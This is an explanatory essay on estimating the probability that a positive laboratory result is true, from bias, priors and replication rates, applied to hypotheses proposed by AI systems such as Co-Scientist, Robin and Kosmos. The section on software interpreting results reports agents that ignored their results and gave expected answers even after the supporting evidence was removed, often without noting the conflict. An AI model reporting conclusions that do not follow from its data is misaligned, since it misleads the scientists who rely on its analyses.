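Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) propose judging a test by the odds of correctly versus incorrectly rejecting the null hypothesis, partly because researchers commonly ignore power when they interpret a significant result. In the example, cutting the power from 0.80 to 0.20 at the same p-value threshold lowers the likelihood ratio to 8 and the posterior probability to 47 per cent.

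A stricter threshold raises the ratio. By the usual normal approximation, an experiment with 0.80 power at p ≤ 0.05 has 0.50 power at p ≤ 0.005. At the stricter threshold, 0.25 per cent of false hypotheses pass in the predicted direction, so the ratio is 200. This calculation assumes that false hypotheses pass only by chance.

### Bias limits the likelihood ratio

Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), added the other ways. He defines bias, u, as the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, because of faults in the design, data, analysis or presentation. If α is the false-positive rate from chance alone, a false hypothesis passes either by chance or because bias rescues one of the remaining analyses, so the effective false-positive rate is

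f = α + u(1 − α)

Ioannidis assumes that bias affects true and false hypotheses equally, so it also produces positive results for some true hypotheses that the experiment would have missed, and w becomes power + u(1 − power). Putting both into the formula for T gives his result. In older copies of the paper, the table behind this result is missing parentheses in the entry for false positives, which Ioannidis restored in a 2022 *Correction*.

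His example is a search through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60 per cent power and α = 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 12, so a significant result raises the probability that a variant affects risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. A bias of u = 0.10 cuts the ratio to 0.64/0.145 = 4.4. Under this model the ratio can never exceed 1/u, which is 10 here, however large the experiment or small the p-value.

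Repeated testing by different teams has a similar effect if only the successes attract notice. If ten teams test the same false hypothesis at α = 0.05, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them gets a significant result. In the gene example this lowers the likelihood ratio to about 2.5. (The paper gives a posterior of 1.5 in 10,000 for this case, but its own formula gives 2.5.)

Ioannidis used the formula to estimate how often findings are true in different kinds of research. For a well-run randomised trial of a treatment that has an even chance of working, the formula gives about 85 per cent, assuming 0.80 power and u = 0.10. For well-powered exploratory epidemiology with prior odds of 1 to 10, the figure may be only one in five. These figures depend on the values he chose for the prior and the bias. Wilson and Wixted (2023), in *On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible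 World of Underlying Effect Sizes*, object that Ioannidis shows what could be true under certain assumptions but never checks those assumptions against replication data.

### From the replication rate to the share of true findings

Replication data make such a check possible, because the rate at which findings replicate depends on how many of them are true. If a share T of the original positives are true, each of these has a probability equal to the replication's power of being significant again. Each of the others has a 0.025 chance of being significant in the same direction. The expected replication rate, R, is therefore

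R = T × power + (1 − T) × 0.025

Solving for T gives

T = (R − 0.025) / (power − 0.025)

For the cancer biology project, R is 0.43 and the power to detect the effects as first reported was about 0.87, so T = 0.405/0.845, or about 0.48. The confidence interval for R, 25 to 62 per cent, gives values of T from 0.27 to 0.70, and this range reflects only sampling error.

The calculation assumes that a false finding can pass the replication only by chance. This is reasonable if the false finding came from selective analysis, because registered plans and full reporting prevent the replicating laboratory from analysing its data selectively. But they don't prevent a fault that both experiments share. If KIRA6 merely interfered with the colour reaction, for example, its result would still count towards T. T is therefore the share of findings whose effect recurs in that kind of experiment, and the share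 that are also correctly explained must be lower.

The formula also assumes that a false finding can be significant in the opposite direction only by chance. If T were 0.48, we would expect about one such reversal among the 97 cancer biology effects, but there were seven. Some may have come from the same experiment, but chance is unlikely to explain them all. As in SCORE, differences between the original and the repeat probably account for some of them. Those differences could also have made some true findings fail to replicate, so the formula gives a rough estimate at best.

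### If the true effects are smaller than reported

The average power of 0.87 assumes that the effects are as large as first reported, but nearly all of them were smaller in the replications. If the average power for the true effects was really 0.60, T rises from 0.48 to 0.405/0.575, or about 0.70. If it was 0.50, T is 0.85. If it was 0.43, every original finding could have been true, and the failed replications would all have missed real effects.

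The same range appears in other projects. In the table, the lower power for SCORE is roughly a typical replication's power to detect an effect as small as the project's median effect. The lower power for psychology comes from a model by Wilson and Wixted, and the lower figures for the laboratory projects are illustrations.

| Findings | Replication rate | T if power is as planned | T if power is lower |
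|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer biology, all positive effects | 43% | 48% (power 0.87) | 70% (power 0.60) |
| Cancer biology, without animals | 54% | 61% (power 0.87) | 90% (power 0.60) |
| Brazil, adequate power | 26% | 30% (power 0.80) | 41% (power 0.60) |
| SCORE, by paper | 49% | 48% (power 0.996) | 75% (power 0.65) |
| Psychology, 2015 | 36% | 37% (power 0.92) | 72% (power 0.49) |

Both rows are approximate, because the cancer project's power for experiments without animals may have differed from its overall figure, and 0.80 is the minimum power for the Brazilian experiments counted here. Even so, the cancer biology rate fits a literature in which about half the findings are true, and the SCORE rate fits one in which more than two-thirds are.

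In Wilson and Wixted's simplest model of psychology, 91 per cent of significant findings are true, but only 58 per cent would replicate. The model assumes that half of all tested hypotheses are true, true effects are 0.50 standard deviations, the original experiments have 50 per cent power, and nobody uses questionable research practices. Fewer findings replicate than are true because significant results exaggerate the effect, so the published estimates would average 0.79 standard deviations. A replication planned for 92 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.79 has only 63 per cent power to detect the true effect of 0.50.

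In a second version, the true effects are 0.60 in the original studies but 0.50 under the replications' slightly different conditions. Power falls to 49 per cent and the expected replication rate to 45 per cent, although 91 per cent of the findings are still true. The observed rate was 36 per cent, and Wilson and Wixted attribute the remaining gap to questionable practices, imperfect replications or both.

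That remaining gap matters more than it seems to, because with their own power of 0.49, a replication rate of 36 per cent gives a T of 72 per cent, well below 91 per cent. Their models also predict that 85 per cent of the replications that missed significance would go in the original direction, but only 73 per cent did. Pure noise would give 50 per cent, so some of the failed replications were of real effects. The models probably overstate how many.

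The direction of the results also helps to narrow the range for cancer biology. If true effects never reversed, the share of replications that went the same way as the original fits a T of 0.58. With that value, the observed replication rate of 43 per cent implies an average power of about 0.72. If 5 per cent of true effects reversed by chance, T would be about 0.64. A reasonable central guess for T is therefore about 0.6, but the data come from only 23 papers, so the true value could easily be 0.4 or 0.8.

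We can apply the same formula to the adjusted replication chances for KIRA6. If the experiments behind those chances had an average power of 0.87, the probability that KG-1a cells really are more sensitive than control cells is 37 to 62 per cent with three separate runs and 16 to 34 per cent with one plate. If their average power was 0.60, the ranges are 55 to 91 per cent and 23 to 50 per cent. For three separate runs, 60 per cent is a reasonable single estimate, but it is very uncertain.

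### Improbable hypotheses or lenient tests

Even if we knew T exactly, we would not know why it was high or low. A low share of true findings can mean that researchers test improbable hypotheses or that their tests produce too many false positives. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* lists both, along with low power in the original studies, as possible reasons why about half of findings in the social sciences replicate.

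For the cancer biology figure of 0.48, the posterior odds are about 0.92. With a clean test, which has 0.80 power and lets through only 2.5 per cent of false hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 32. The prior odds must then have been 0.92/32, a prior probability of about 3 per cent. If bias raised the effective false-positive rate to 0.30, the ratio is only 2.7, and the prior must have been about 26 per cent. (In Ioannidis's model, a rate of 0.30 corresponds to u of about 0.28. Bias would then also help true hypotheses to pass, which raises the ratio to 2.9 and changes little else.)

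| | Clean test | Biased test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 3% | 26% |
| Chance that a true hypothesis passes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance that a false hypothesis passes | 0.025 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood ratio | 32 | 2.7 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 48% | 48% |
| Share of all tests that come out positive | 5% | 43% |

Both columns lead to the same replication rate, because the replication project covers only positive results. For another finding from the same field, tested in the same way, 48 per cent is the right starting point whichever column is correct. The difference between the columns matters when the hypotheses come from a different source.

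Suppose a new source proposes hypotheses of which 10 per cent are true, and the same laboratories test them. If the test is clean, the field's usual prior is 3 per cent, so the new source is better than the field, and 78 per cent of its positive results will be true. If the test is biased, the field's usual prior is 26 per cent, so the new source is worse, and only 23 per cent will be true. A replication project with 0.87 power would replicate 68 per cent of these positive results in the first case and 22 per cent in the second. A field's replication rate therefore carries over to a new source only if that source has about the same prior as the field and the tests are as lenient as before. Hypotheses from an AI system may have a higher or lower prior than those from human scientists, so the field's replication rate may not apply to them.

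The false-positive rate of 0.30 is high but plausible. Simmons and colleagues showed in 2011 that common ways of analysing data flexibly can raise the risk of a false positive from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent in some scenarios, as Replication Index's *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates* (2026) recounts. Counting wells as separate experiments raises the risk too. The 29 per cent calculated earlier for six wells of each kind on one plate includes false positives in both directions, so the rate in the direction the laboratory hoped for is about 15 per cent.

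The last row of the table suggests a check that a laboratory can make from its own records, by counting how many of the hypotheses it tested came out positive. Published papers can't provide this count because journals rarely print failures. If only one in twenty came out positive, the laboratory's tests can't be letting through 30 per cent of false hypotheses. If nearly half did, either many of the hypotheses were true or the tests are lenient, and the count alone can't show which. The laboratory could measure the false-positive rate directly by running some compounds known to do nothing through the same procedure, without telling the people who analyse the data.

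### Published estimates of the prior

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, estimated the prior probabilities of 44 psychology findings from prediction markets in which other researchers traded on whether each finding would replicate. They treated the final price as that finding's replication rate, R. They then solved for the probability that the finding was true given the original study, using the formula above with a false-positive rate of 0.05 instead of 0.025. To recover the prior, they divided the odds of the finding being true by the original study's likelihood ratio.

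One of the 44 hypotheses was that sugary lemonade makes mentally tired people rely less on intuition when making choices. The market price was 13.2 per cent and the planned replication, which later failed, had 0.79 power, so the probability of the hypothesis after the original study was (0.132 − 0.05)/(0.79 − 0.05), or about 11 per cent. The original study had an estimated power of 0.60, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12 and a prior probability of about 1 per cent.

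Across the 44 findings, the median prior probability of being true was 8.8 per cent (range 0.7 to 66 per cent). After the original positive result, the median rose to 56 per cent. It then rose to 98 per cent for the findings that replicated and fell to 6.3 per cent for those that did not.

Dreber and colleagues' estimate of 8.8 per cent assumes a false-positive rate of 5 per cent for every original study, with no allowance for bias. If the effective rate was 30 per cent and the power 0.80, a posterior of 56 per cent would need a prior of about 32 per cent. They also estimated the power of each original study from its own p-value. This tends to exaggerate power when only significant results are published, which makes the prior look too low. On the other hand, the average market price implied that 55 per cent of the findings would replicate, but only 16 of the 41 completed replications (39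 per cent) succeeded, so the true prior was probably lower than the prices suggest.

Wilson and Wixted's *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect* (2018) used the direction of the results instead of market prices. When there is no effect, a replication reverses direction half the time by chance, so if we assume that true effects never reverse, the share of findings with no effect is twice the share of reversals. According to Replication Index, about a quarter of the social psychology replications reversed, which implies that half the findings had no effect. All of these findings were significant the first time, so this half estimates 1 − T. To get the prior, we still have to divide the odds by a likelihood ratio. A T of 0.5 implies a prior of about 3 per cent with the clean ratio of 32, and about 27 per cent with the biased ratio of 2.7.

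The 2018 paper concluded that prior odds were lower in social psychology than in cognitive psychology, which could explain why fewer social psychology findings replicated. Because risky hypotheses can lead to important discoveries, the paper doesn't treat low prior odds as a fault. But researchers who test such hypotheses need stricter significance thresholds, higher power or both to match the replication rate of a more cautious field.

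Replication Index rejects the method because true effects sometimes reverse. An experiment with little power gives an estimate so noisy that it can easily fall on the wrong side of zero. A reversal rate of 25 per cent could arise even if every effect were real, provided all the experiments had about 10 per cent power. Replication Index tested the method on 30 replication results from the *Many Labs 5* project. Seven had reversed, which under the method implies that 46 per cent had no effect. But a model in which every effect was real and the average power was about 17 per cent would produce a similar number of reversals. Replication Index estimates that the share of false positives could be anywhere from 11 to 100 per cent.

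This criticism weakens the 2018 estimate and casts doubt on the comparison between the two fields, since smaller true effects in social psychology would produce more reversals even if the prior were the same. None of these estimates comes from laboratory biology, so a laboratory that wants to use one for a cell assay should treat any value from about 3 to 30 per cent as plausible and check how much its conclusion changes across that range.

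### If no effect is exactly zero

All of these calculations divide hypotheses into true ones, with an effect, and false ones, with none. Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2022), in *Theoretical false positive psychology*, point out that the effect may never be exactly zero, because many incidental factors can introduce small differences. Any compound added to a cell culture probably changes the cells' growth slightly, if only by altering the liquid they live in. If no effect is exactly zero, no hypothesis is strictly false, and a prior probability of 10 per cent that a hypothesis is true has no clear meaning.

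The usual reply, also given in Replication Index, is to count an effect as absent when it is too small to matter. For psychology, Replication Index suggests a default cutoff of 0.2 standard deviations, or a correlation of 0.1. The formulas then work as before, except that the false-positive rate becomes the chance that a negligible effect passes the test, and this chance grows with the size of the experiment.

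Suppose the true difference is 0.1 standard deviations, too small to be worth pursuing. By the usual normal approximation, an experiment with 50 units in each group will find it significant in the expected direction about 7 per cent of the time. This rises to about 35 per cent with 500 units in each group, and with 5,000 the result is almost always significant. The power to detect worthwhile effects can't exceed 1, so a very large experiment that tests only whether an effect differs from zero can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A significant result from such an experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the effect is worth pursuing. The sociology papers in SCORE, with their tiny replication effects, may be an example.

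The remedy is to choose the smallest effect of interest before the experiment and test whether the effect is larger than that, instead of larger than zero. For KIRA6, a laboratory might decide that the compound is interesting only if the leukaemia cells are at least three times as sensitive as the control cells. The hypothesis is then true if the real ratio is at least three, and false if it is only 1.1. A second experiment supports the hypothesis only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio lies above three. This is harder to achieve than an ordinary significant result, so a replication rate based on significance alone will overestimate how often it happens.

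## What changes when the hypothesis comes from an AI system

Whether a field's replication rate applies to AI-proposed hypotheses depends on how likely they are to be true before testing and how leniently laboratories test them. The laboratory evidence for the two best-documented systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, comes from a few dozen tests that the developers ran alone or with collaborators.

### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

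KIRA6 came from the harder of two tests of Co-Scientist on AML. In the easier one, Gottweis and colleagues had the system search a list of 2,300 approved drugs. They gave its 30 top-ranked candidates for AML to oncologists, who picked five with plausible mechanisms. Three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the viability of leukaemia cells. The other two did little or nothing in the MOLM-13 line.

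For the harder test, the team asked the system for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence in AML, and withheld expert feedback and outside data on the genes that cancer cells depend on. Specialists again made the final choice, and one of the three drugs, KIRA6, was active. This result may understate how many were active, because the paper's curves for the other two, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, come from the MOLM-13 cell line, where KIRA6 was also weak.

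Gottweis and colleagues report that all attempts at replication succeeded, but for the cell experiments these attempts were their own triplicates. They did not blind anyone, explaining that a machine reads the plates and that whoever prepares the doses has to know which drug it is. Automatic reading removes one source of bias, but the same person still handles the treated and control wells.

The team also tested seven drug combinations that the system had proposed. In MOLM-13 cells the drugs mostly did more together than their separate effects predicted. In KG-1a cells the results were mixed, and in some combinations the drugs worked against each other.

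In a separate project on liver fibrosis, experts selected three of the system's top-ranked targets. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Excluding the combinations, six of 11 proposals passed their first laboratory test, a rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 23 to 83 per cent.

Another case needed no new experiment because researchers had already worked out how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species, but had not yet published the answer. They gave Co-Scientist a little background, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. This is good evidence that the system can reach a correct answer it could not have looked up. But it is only one question, and the people who chose it already knew that it had an interesting answer.

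### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse, an AI research laboratory, built Robin, a system that proposes experiments and analyses their results. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a common cause of blindness. The system searched 151 papers, then listed and ranked ten possible disease mechanisms. Its first choice was to boost phagocytosis, the process by which a layer of cells behind the retina engulfs and clears debris. After searching about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs, which a language model ranked by comparing them in pairs. The researchers tested the top five.

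The team gave retinal cells each treatment for an hour, while control cells received only the solvent. They then added beads that glow once inside a cell's acidic digestive compartments. Three hours later they measured uptake with a flow cytometer, which reads the light from one cell at a time. Robin had suggested using fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because they were available, so the assay measured uptake of plastic beads as a stand-in for uptake of the debris that matters in the disease.

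One of the five, Y-27632, increased uptake. It blocks an enzyme called ROCK, and Robin's literature search had included a paper showing that it improved phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors. The first success was therefore close to a repeat of a published finding. Robin then proposed a second batch, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

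The size of ripasudil's effect depended on whether software or a person analysed the data. Robin's analysis software found a 7.5-fold increase in uptake over the control, while a human analysis of the experiment found 1.75-fold. Analysing flow cytometry data involves deciding which readings to discard as debris, clumps or dead cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can change the conclusion. With the same spread between units, a second laboratory would need about 75 times as many experimental units to detect the smaller increase (75 per cent) as the larger one (650 per cent). *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a separate account of the work, gives much closer figures of 1.89-fold for the software and 1.75-fold for people, which probably reflects a revised analysis.

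That account reports two effective drugs, and the preprint describes 15 tests, for a hit rate of 13 per cent. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say the first round covered ten drugs instead of five, which would lower the rate to 10 per cent. When *Nature* published the work in May 2026, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues added that the paper included validation in primary human retinal cells and another candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

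Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry AMD before. That may be true of proposals based on phagocytosis, but *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had already reported that the drug reduced inflammation in RPE cells, and discussed AMD as one disease that such inflammation can lead to.

It is unclear whether an independent laboratory has repeated the KIRA6 or ripasudil result, or how these systems' later hypotheses have fared.

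### An outside audit of Kosmos

Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature and analyses existing datasets. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) checked three of its hypotheses about radiation biology by testing whether each claimed pattern was stronger than the pattern randomly chosen genes would produce in the same data.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines the correlation was weak and negative, and 76 per cent of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but four cell lines are too few to decide it, because even a perfect rank correlation among four points has a p-value of 0.083.

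The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes before radiation would predict how breast cancer cells respond to it. OGT predicted the response no better than a typical gene, but CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with it across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39 per cent of random genes matched.

The third, a set of 12 genes meant to predict the return of prostate cancer after radiotherapy, shows why the choice of comparison matters. The ordinary test gave p = 0.007, but 37 per cent of random 12-gene sets separated the patients at least as widely, probably because many genes vary with how fast a tumour grows. However, the set's score ranked patients by risk better than all but 1.7 per cent of random sets did. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the result as ambiguous.

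They count one success, one failure and one uncertain result. Counting OGT and CDO1 separately gives one supported claim in four. The audit used the same datasets that Kosmos analysed, so it was a test of robustness, not replication. This matters most for CDO1, because if Kosmos picked the gene for standing out in these 16 cell lines, the audit would be almost certain to find the same thing.

| Case | Tested | Who chose | Test | Positive |
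|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, known drugs for AML | 5 of 30 | Oncologists | Cell survival | 3 |
| Co-Scientist, new drugs for AML | 3 | Specialists | Cell survival | 1 |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 | Specialists | Scarring in organoids | 2 |
| Robin, first round | 5 of 30 | Top of Robin's ranking | Bead uptake | 1 |
| Robin, second round | 10 | FutureHouse team | Bead uptake | 1 |
| Kosmos audit | 4 claims | Auditors | Re-analysis of the same data | 1, and 1 ambiguous |

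### Reasons to expect better than the published rates

An AI system can record its prediction before anyone runs the experiment. The predictions behind published findings often weren't recorded in advance, and the resulting bias is a large part of what could raise the effective false-positive rate from 2.5 per cent towards 30 per cent. If recording the prediction first removes that bias, a positive result for an AI-proposed hypothesis deserves more trust than a typical published one.

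The Co-Scientist paper also reports that pravastatin, dimethyl fumarate, nanvuranlat and leflunomide did little, so readers can work out a hit rate. An ordinary paper about KIRA6 might have left these drugs out.

But a prediction protects only what it specifies. Co-Scientist named KIRA6 as a candidate for AML before the test. Gottweis and colleagues suggested that it works best on primitive, stem-like cells, but they based this on differences between the cell lines, so the narrower claim still needs its own test. Robin also chose ripasudil before the test, but the decisions about which readings to discard came afterwards and changed the result fourfold. In the Kosmos audit, the hypotheses and tests shared the same data, so this protection may have been missing altogether.

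Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose that AI systems register every hypothesis in a public repository before any simulation or laboratory test begins. Software can do this with one automatic request. The registry would fix the predictions and record how many failed. It would be more useful if each entry named the cell line, the dose range and the size of effect that would count as success.

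A high prior could also make AI-proposed hypotheses more reliable than the published average. These systems can search far more papers than a person can, and they discard low-ranked ideas before anyone runs an experiment. But there is little evidence that their ranking works. Co-Scientist's scores for its own hypotheses rose the longer it ran, but a language model produces those scores by comparing the hypotheses with one another, and Gottweis and colleagues caution that they are not an independent measure of truth.

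A direct test of the ranking would compare top-ranked drugs with drugs drawn at random from the same list of 2,300, in the same assay. Without that comparison, three successes out of five are hard to interpret. Many drugs slow the growth of cultured cells at a high enough dose, and the oncologists had already chosen the most plausible candidates, so the ranking may have contributed little to the successes.

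### Reasons to expect worse

AI systems can generate hypotheses with little expert time. For the leukaemia work, an expert clinician spent less than an hour describing the goal and about three hours reviewing the output. Having many hypotheses does not make any particular one less likely to be true, but it encourages laboratories to test lower-ranked ones, which have lower priors, and to announce only the successes. If a laboratory tests 20 useless compounds with a clean test that has a false-positive rate of 0.025, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. A reader who hears only about that one should use a false-positive rate of 0.40 instead, which caps the likelihood ratio at 2.5.

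It is also hard to tell how many tests went unreported. Gottweis and colleagues entered 203 research goals into Co-Scientist for their computer evaluations and describe real-world validation in three areas. It would help to know whether any of the other goals were tested in a laboratory and failed.

The prior may be low because users ask for novel hypotheses. A drug with no published tests against a disease may be an overlooked opportunity, or several laboratories may have tested it and never published the failure. In the Co-Scientist results, three of five drugs worked when earlier evidence was allowed, and one of three worked when it was not. That fits a lower prior for novel hypotheses, but numbers this small would often differ that much by chance.

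The systems also learn from a literature whose findings often fail to replicate. Gottweis and colleagues list this among their system's limitations, along with its reliance on open-access papers and its lack of access to negative results. Suppose a hypothesis depends on two published findings, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being true, which seemed a reasonable guess for cancer biology. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36 per cent, and the hypothesis could still be wrong for other reasons.

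Human scientists hear from colleagues about failed experiments that were never published. Bisht and colleagues argue that this knowledge is missing from the text that language models learn from. They cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model then predicted the right conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did.

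### When software also interprets the result

Robin and Kosmos analyse data as well as propose hypotheses, so how they treat contrary evidence affects the test itself. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 25,000 runs of AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop and respond to their output. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution.

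In 68 per cent of the runs examined, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. It revised a belief because of contradictory evidence in 26 per cent of runs, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in 7 per cent. It did only slightly better on tasks that required it to form and test hypotheses, ignoring evidence in 60 per cent of runs.

These figures may not apply directly to a laboratory. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, which were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the reasoning steps, including its own. Ignoring an intermediate result in a routine simulation may do no harm.

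More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents biological data and a question, then changed the data. Shuffling the cells and renaming the genes, which leaves the evidence intact, hardly affected the answers. When the evidence for the correct answer was removed, agents running on Claude models still earned 77 per cent of the credit for giving that answer. Reversing the evidence often left the answer unchanged too. A scientist may have good reason to distrust data that contradict established biology, but in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict.

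Such an agent is a poor judge of an experiment because its answer depends more on what it expected than on what happened. By Ioannidis's formula for bias, if an analyst reported the expected result 77 per cent of the time whatever the data showed, a confirmation from that analyst would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.3. The 77 per cent is credit on a benchmark, not a bias rate, so this calculation only illustrates the danger.

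This problem affects the KIRA6 result less, because people ran that assay and fitted the curves with ordinary software. A human re-analysis guarded against it for Robin and cut the reported effect by three-quarters. A laboratory can get the same protection by finalizing the analysis code before the experiment, or by giving the data to an analyst who doesn't know which samples received the drug.

### Agreement between AI systems

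Bisht and colleagues found that agreement among AI systems is weak evidence for a hypothesis, which limits how much confidence a laboratory can gain by testing the hypotheses that several systems agree on. They gave 12 models from four providers about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for new hypotheses that would extend the work. They then measured the similarity of the answers on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For the materials papers, answers from different providers scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. For the biology papers, the scores were 0.69 and 0.76.

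They also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of answers contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten models amounted to only 3.6. Part of the overlap comes from the task, since every model read the same paper first. Ten human readers might overlap too. But the models also share much of their training text, and probably many of its errors, so a second model's approval should add little to a hypothesis's prior probability.

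Convergence also makes it more likely that separate laboratories will unknowingly test the same false hypothesis. If ten laboratories run clean tests of the same hypothesis and only a success is announced, the likelihood ratio falls from 32 to about 4.5. A hypothesis with a 10 per cent prior probability of being true then rises to 33 per cent instead of 78.

### The probability after one positive result

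Some of these arguments raise the probability that a confirmed AI-generated hypothesis is true and others lower it, and nobody has measured the size of these effects. The best available approach is to calculate the posterior for several priors and for both a clean and a lenient test. The table uses the two likelihood ratios from the cancer biology example, 32 for a clean test and 2.7 for one that 30 per cent of false hypotheses pass. It also gives the chance that a repeat in another laboratory, with 0.87 power, would be significant in the same direction.

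| Prior | Posterior, clean test | Repeat succeeds | Posterior, lenient test | Repeat succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 91% | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| 10% | 78% | 68% | 23% | 22% |
| 1% | 24% | 23% | 3% | 5% |

Binimetinib belongs in the top row or above it. It blocks a growth pathway that is often active in AML, and doctors had already tried it in patients with the disease, so an effect on leukaemia cells was plausible from the start.

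KIRA6 fits between the top and middle rows, since other researchers had studied its target in AML but not the compound itself. The earlier estimate of about 60 per cent, for three separate runs, requires a likelihood ratio of 13.5 with a 10 per cent prior, or 4.5 with a 25 per cent prior. Both ratios lie between those of the two columns, so the estimate is consistent with the table. If the three measurements were wells on one plate, the lenient column is the safer choice, which gives a probability between 23 and 47 per cent.

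Which row applies to ripasudil depends on the claim. The claim that it increases bead uptake in retinal cells probably had a prior above 25 per cent, because another ROCK inhibitor had just done so in the same assay. The claim that it helps people with dry AMD might deserve a prior of 1 per cent, but none of the posteriors in that row apply, because the assay did not test that claim. A drug can increase bead uptake without slowing the disease, so the likelihood ratio for benefit to patients is unknown and probably much closer to 1. According to Nature Asia, the Robin team says the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

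The claim about CDO1 belongs in the bottom row, since any one gene out of thousands is unlikely to predict the response to radiation. If Kosmos found the gene by searching the same data, the lenient column applies at best, and the probability is about 3 per cent. If it named the gene from the literature before analysing the data, the evidence is stronger than the clean column assumes, because fewer than one in 250 random genes predicted the response as well. The first thing to check in the system's log is therefore whether Kosmos named the gene before it analysed the data.

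### Replacing the guess with a record

The system's own confidence is not a good substitute for a prior. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent assigned each hypothesis a probability when proposing it. The probabilities for hypotheses it later judged supported largely overlapped with those for hypotheses it judged refuted.

A record of results would be better, but it would need to include more than the share of hypotheses that pass the first assay. One of Co-Scientist's three new leukaemia drugs passed. If the test was clean, that result implies a prior probability of about 40 per cent that a hypothesis is true, and a posterior of 95 per cent for the one that passed. If the test was lenient, the figures are 7 and 16 per cent. With only three tests, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent.

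Repeating the successes in another laboratory resolves the ambiguity. Suppose a laboratory has tested 200 hypotheses from one system in the same assay and 30 passed. A second laboratory repeats all 30 with 0.87 power, and 15 are significant again in the same direction. The formula for converting replication rates then implies that about 56 per cent of the 30 were true. The next hypothesis from that system to pass the assay therefore has a posterior probability of about 56 per cent of being true, an estimate that doesn't require guessing a prior or a likelihood ratio.

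The laboratory can also use these counts to estimate its prior and false-positive rate. About 17 of the 30 successes came from true hypotheses. If the first assay had 0.80 power, the original 200 hypotheses included about 21 true ones, a prior of 10.5 per cent. The other 13 successes came from about 179 false hypotheses, which gives an effective false-positive rate of 7 per cent and a likelihood ratio of about 11. With only 30 repeats, the posterior of 56 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 78 per cent, which is still narrower than the table's range of 23 to 78 per cent for a 10 per cent prior.

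The record has to include every hypothesis that reached the assay, and it applies only to the same system working on similar questions. In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the reasoning ability of the underlying model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, while the software around it accounted for 1.5 per cent. A laboratory should therefore start a new record when the underlying model changes, even if the product keeps its name. Co-Scientist's published results came from Gemini 2.0, so they are a weak guide to a version that runs on a later model.

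## Using a lab assay as the verifier: how many tests, and of what kind

After one positive result, the probability that an AI-proposed hypothesis is true can range from 3 to 91 per cent, depending on its prior probability and how lenient the test was. Further tests can narrow that range, but an assay never settles a question the way a formal proof does.

### What a certificate covers and what it assumes

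A proof certificate holds for every case that its model allows. If engineers prove that a controller keeps a reactor below 50 degrees in their model of the reactor, they gain nothing by checking the proof again, because the result doesn't depend on chance. A positive assay only multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by the likelihood ratio, so the odds can become very high but the hypothesis never becomes certain.

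However, a proof guarantees only what its model covers. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI framework quotes and answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's examples include the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. Dickson adds that a proof about a physical system needs detailed measurements of the system's starting state.

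The reply is that the guarantees do concern a model, but the model can be sound without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not what the temperature will be. A monitor can then check incoming data against the model and switch to a more cautious backup system when they disagree.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple case to show how doubt about the model affects the guarantee. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a property proved for n steps will hold in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1 per cent chance of error per step, that is about 90 per cent after 100 steps. The proof is still valid, but its guarantee about the real world is only probabilistic.

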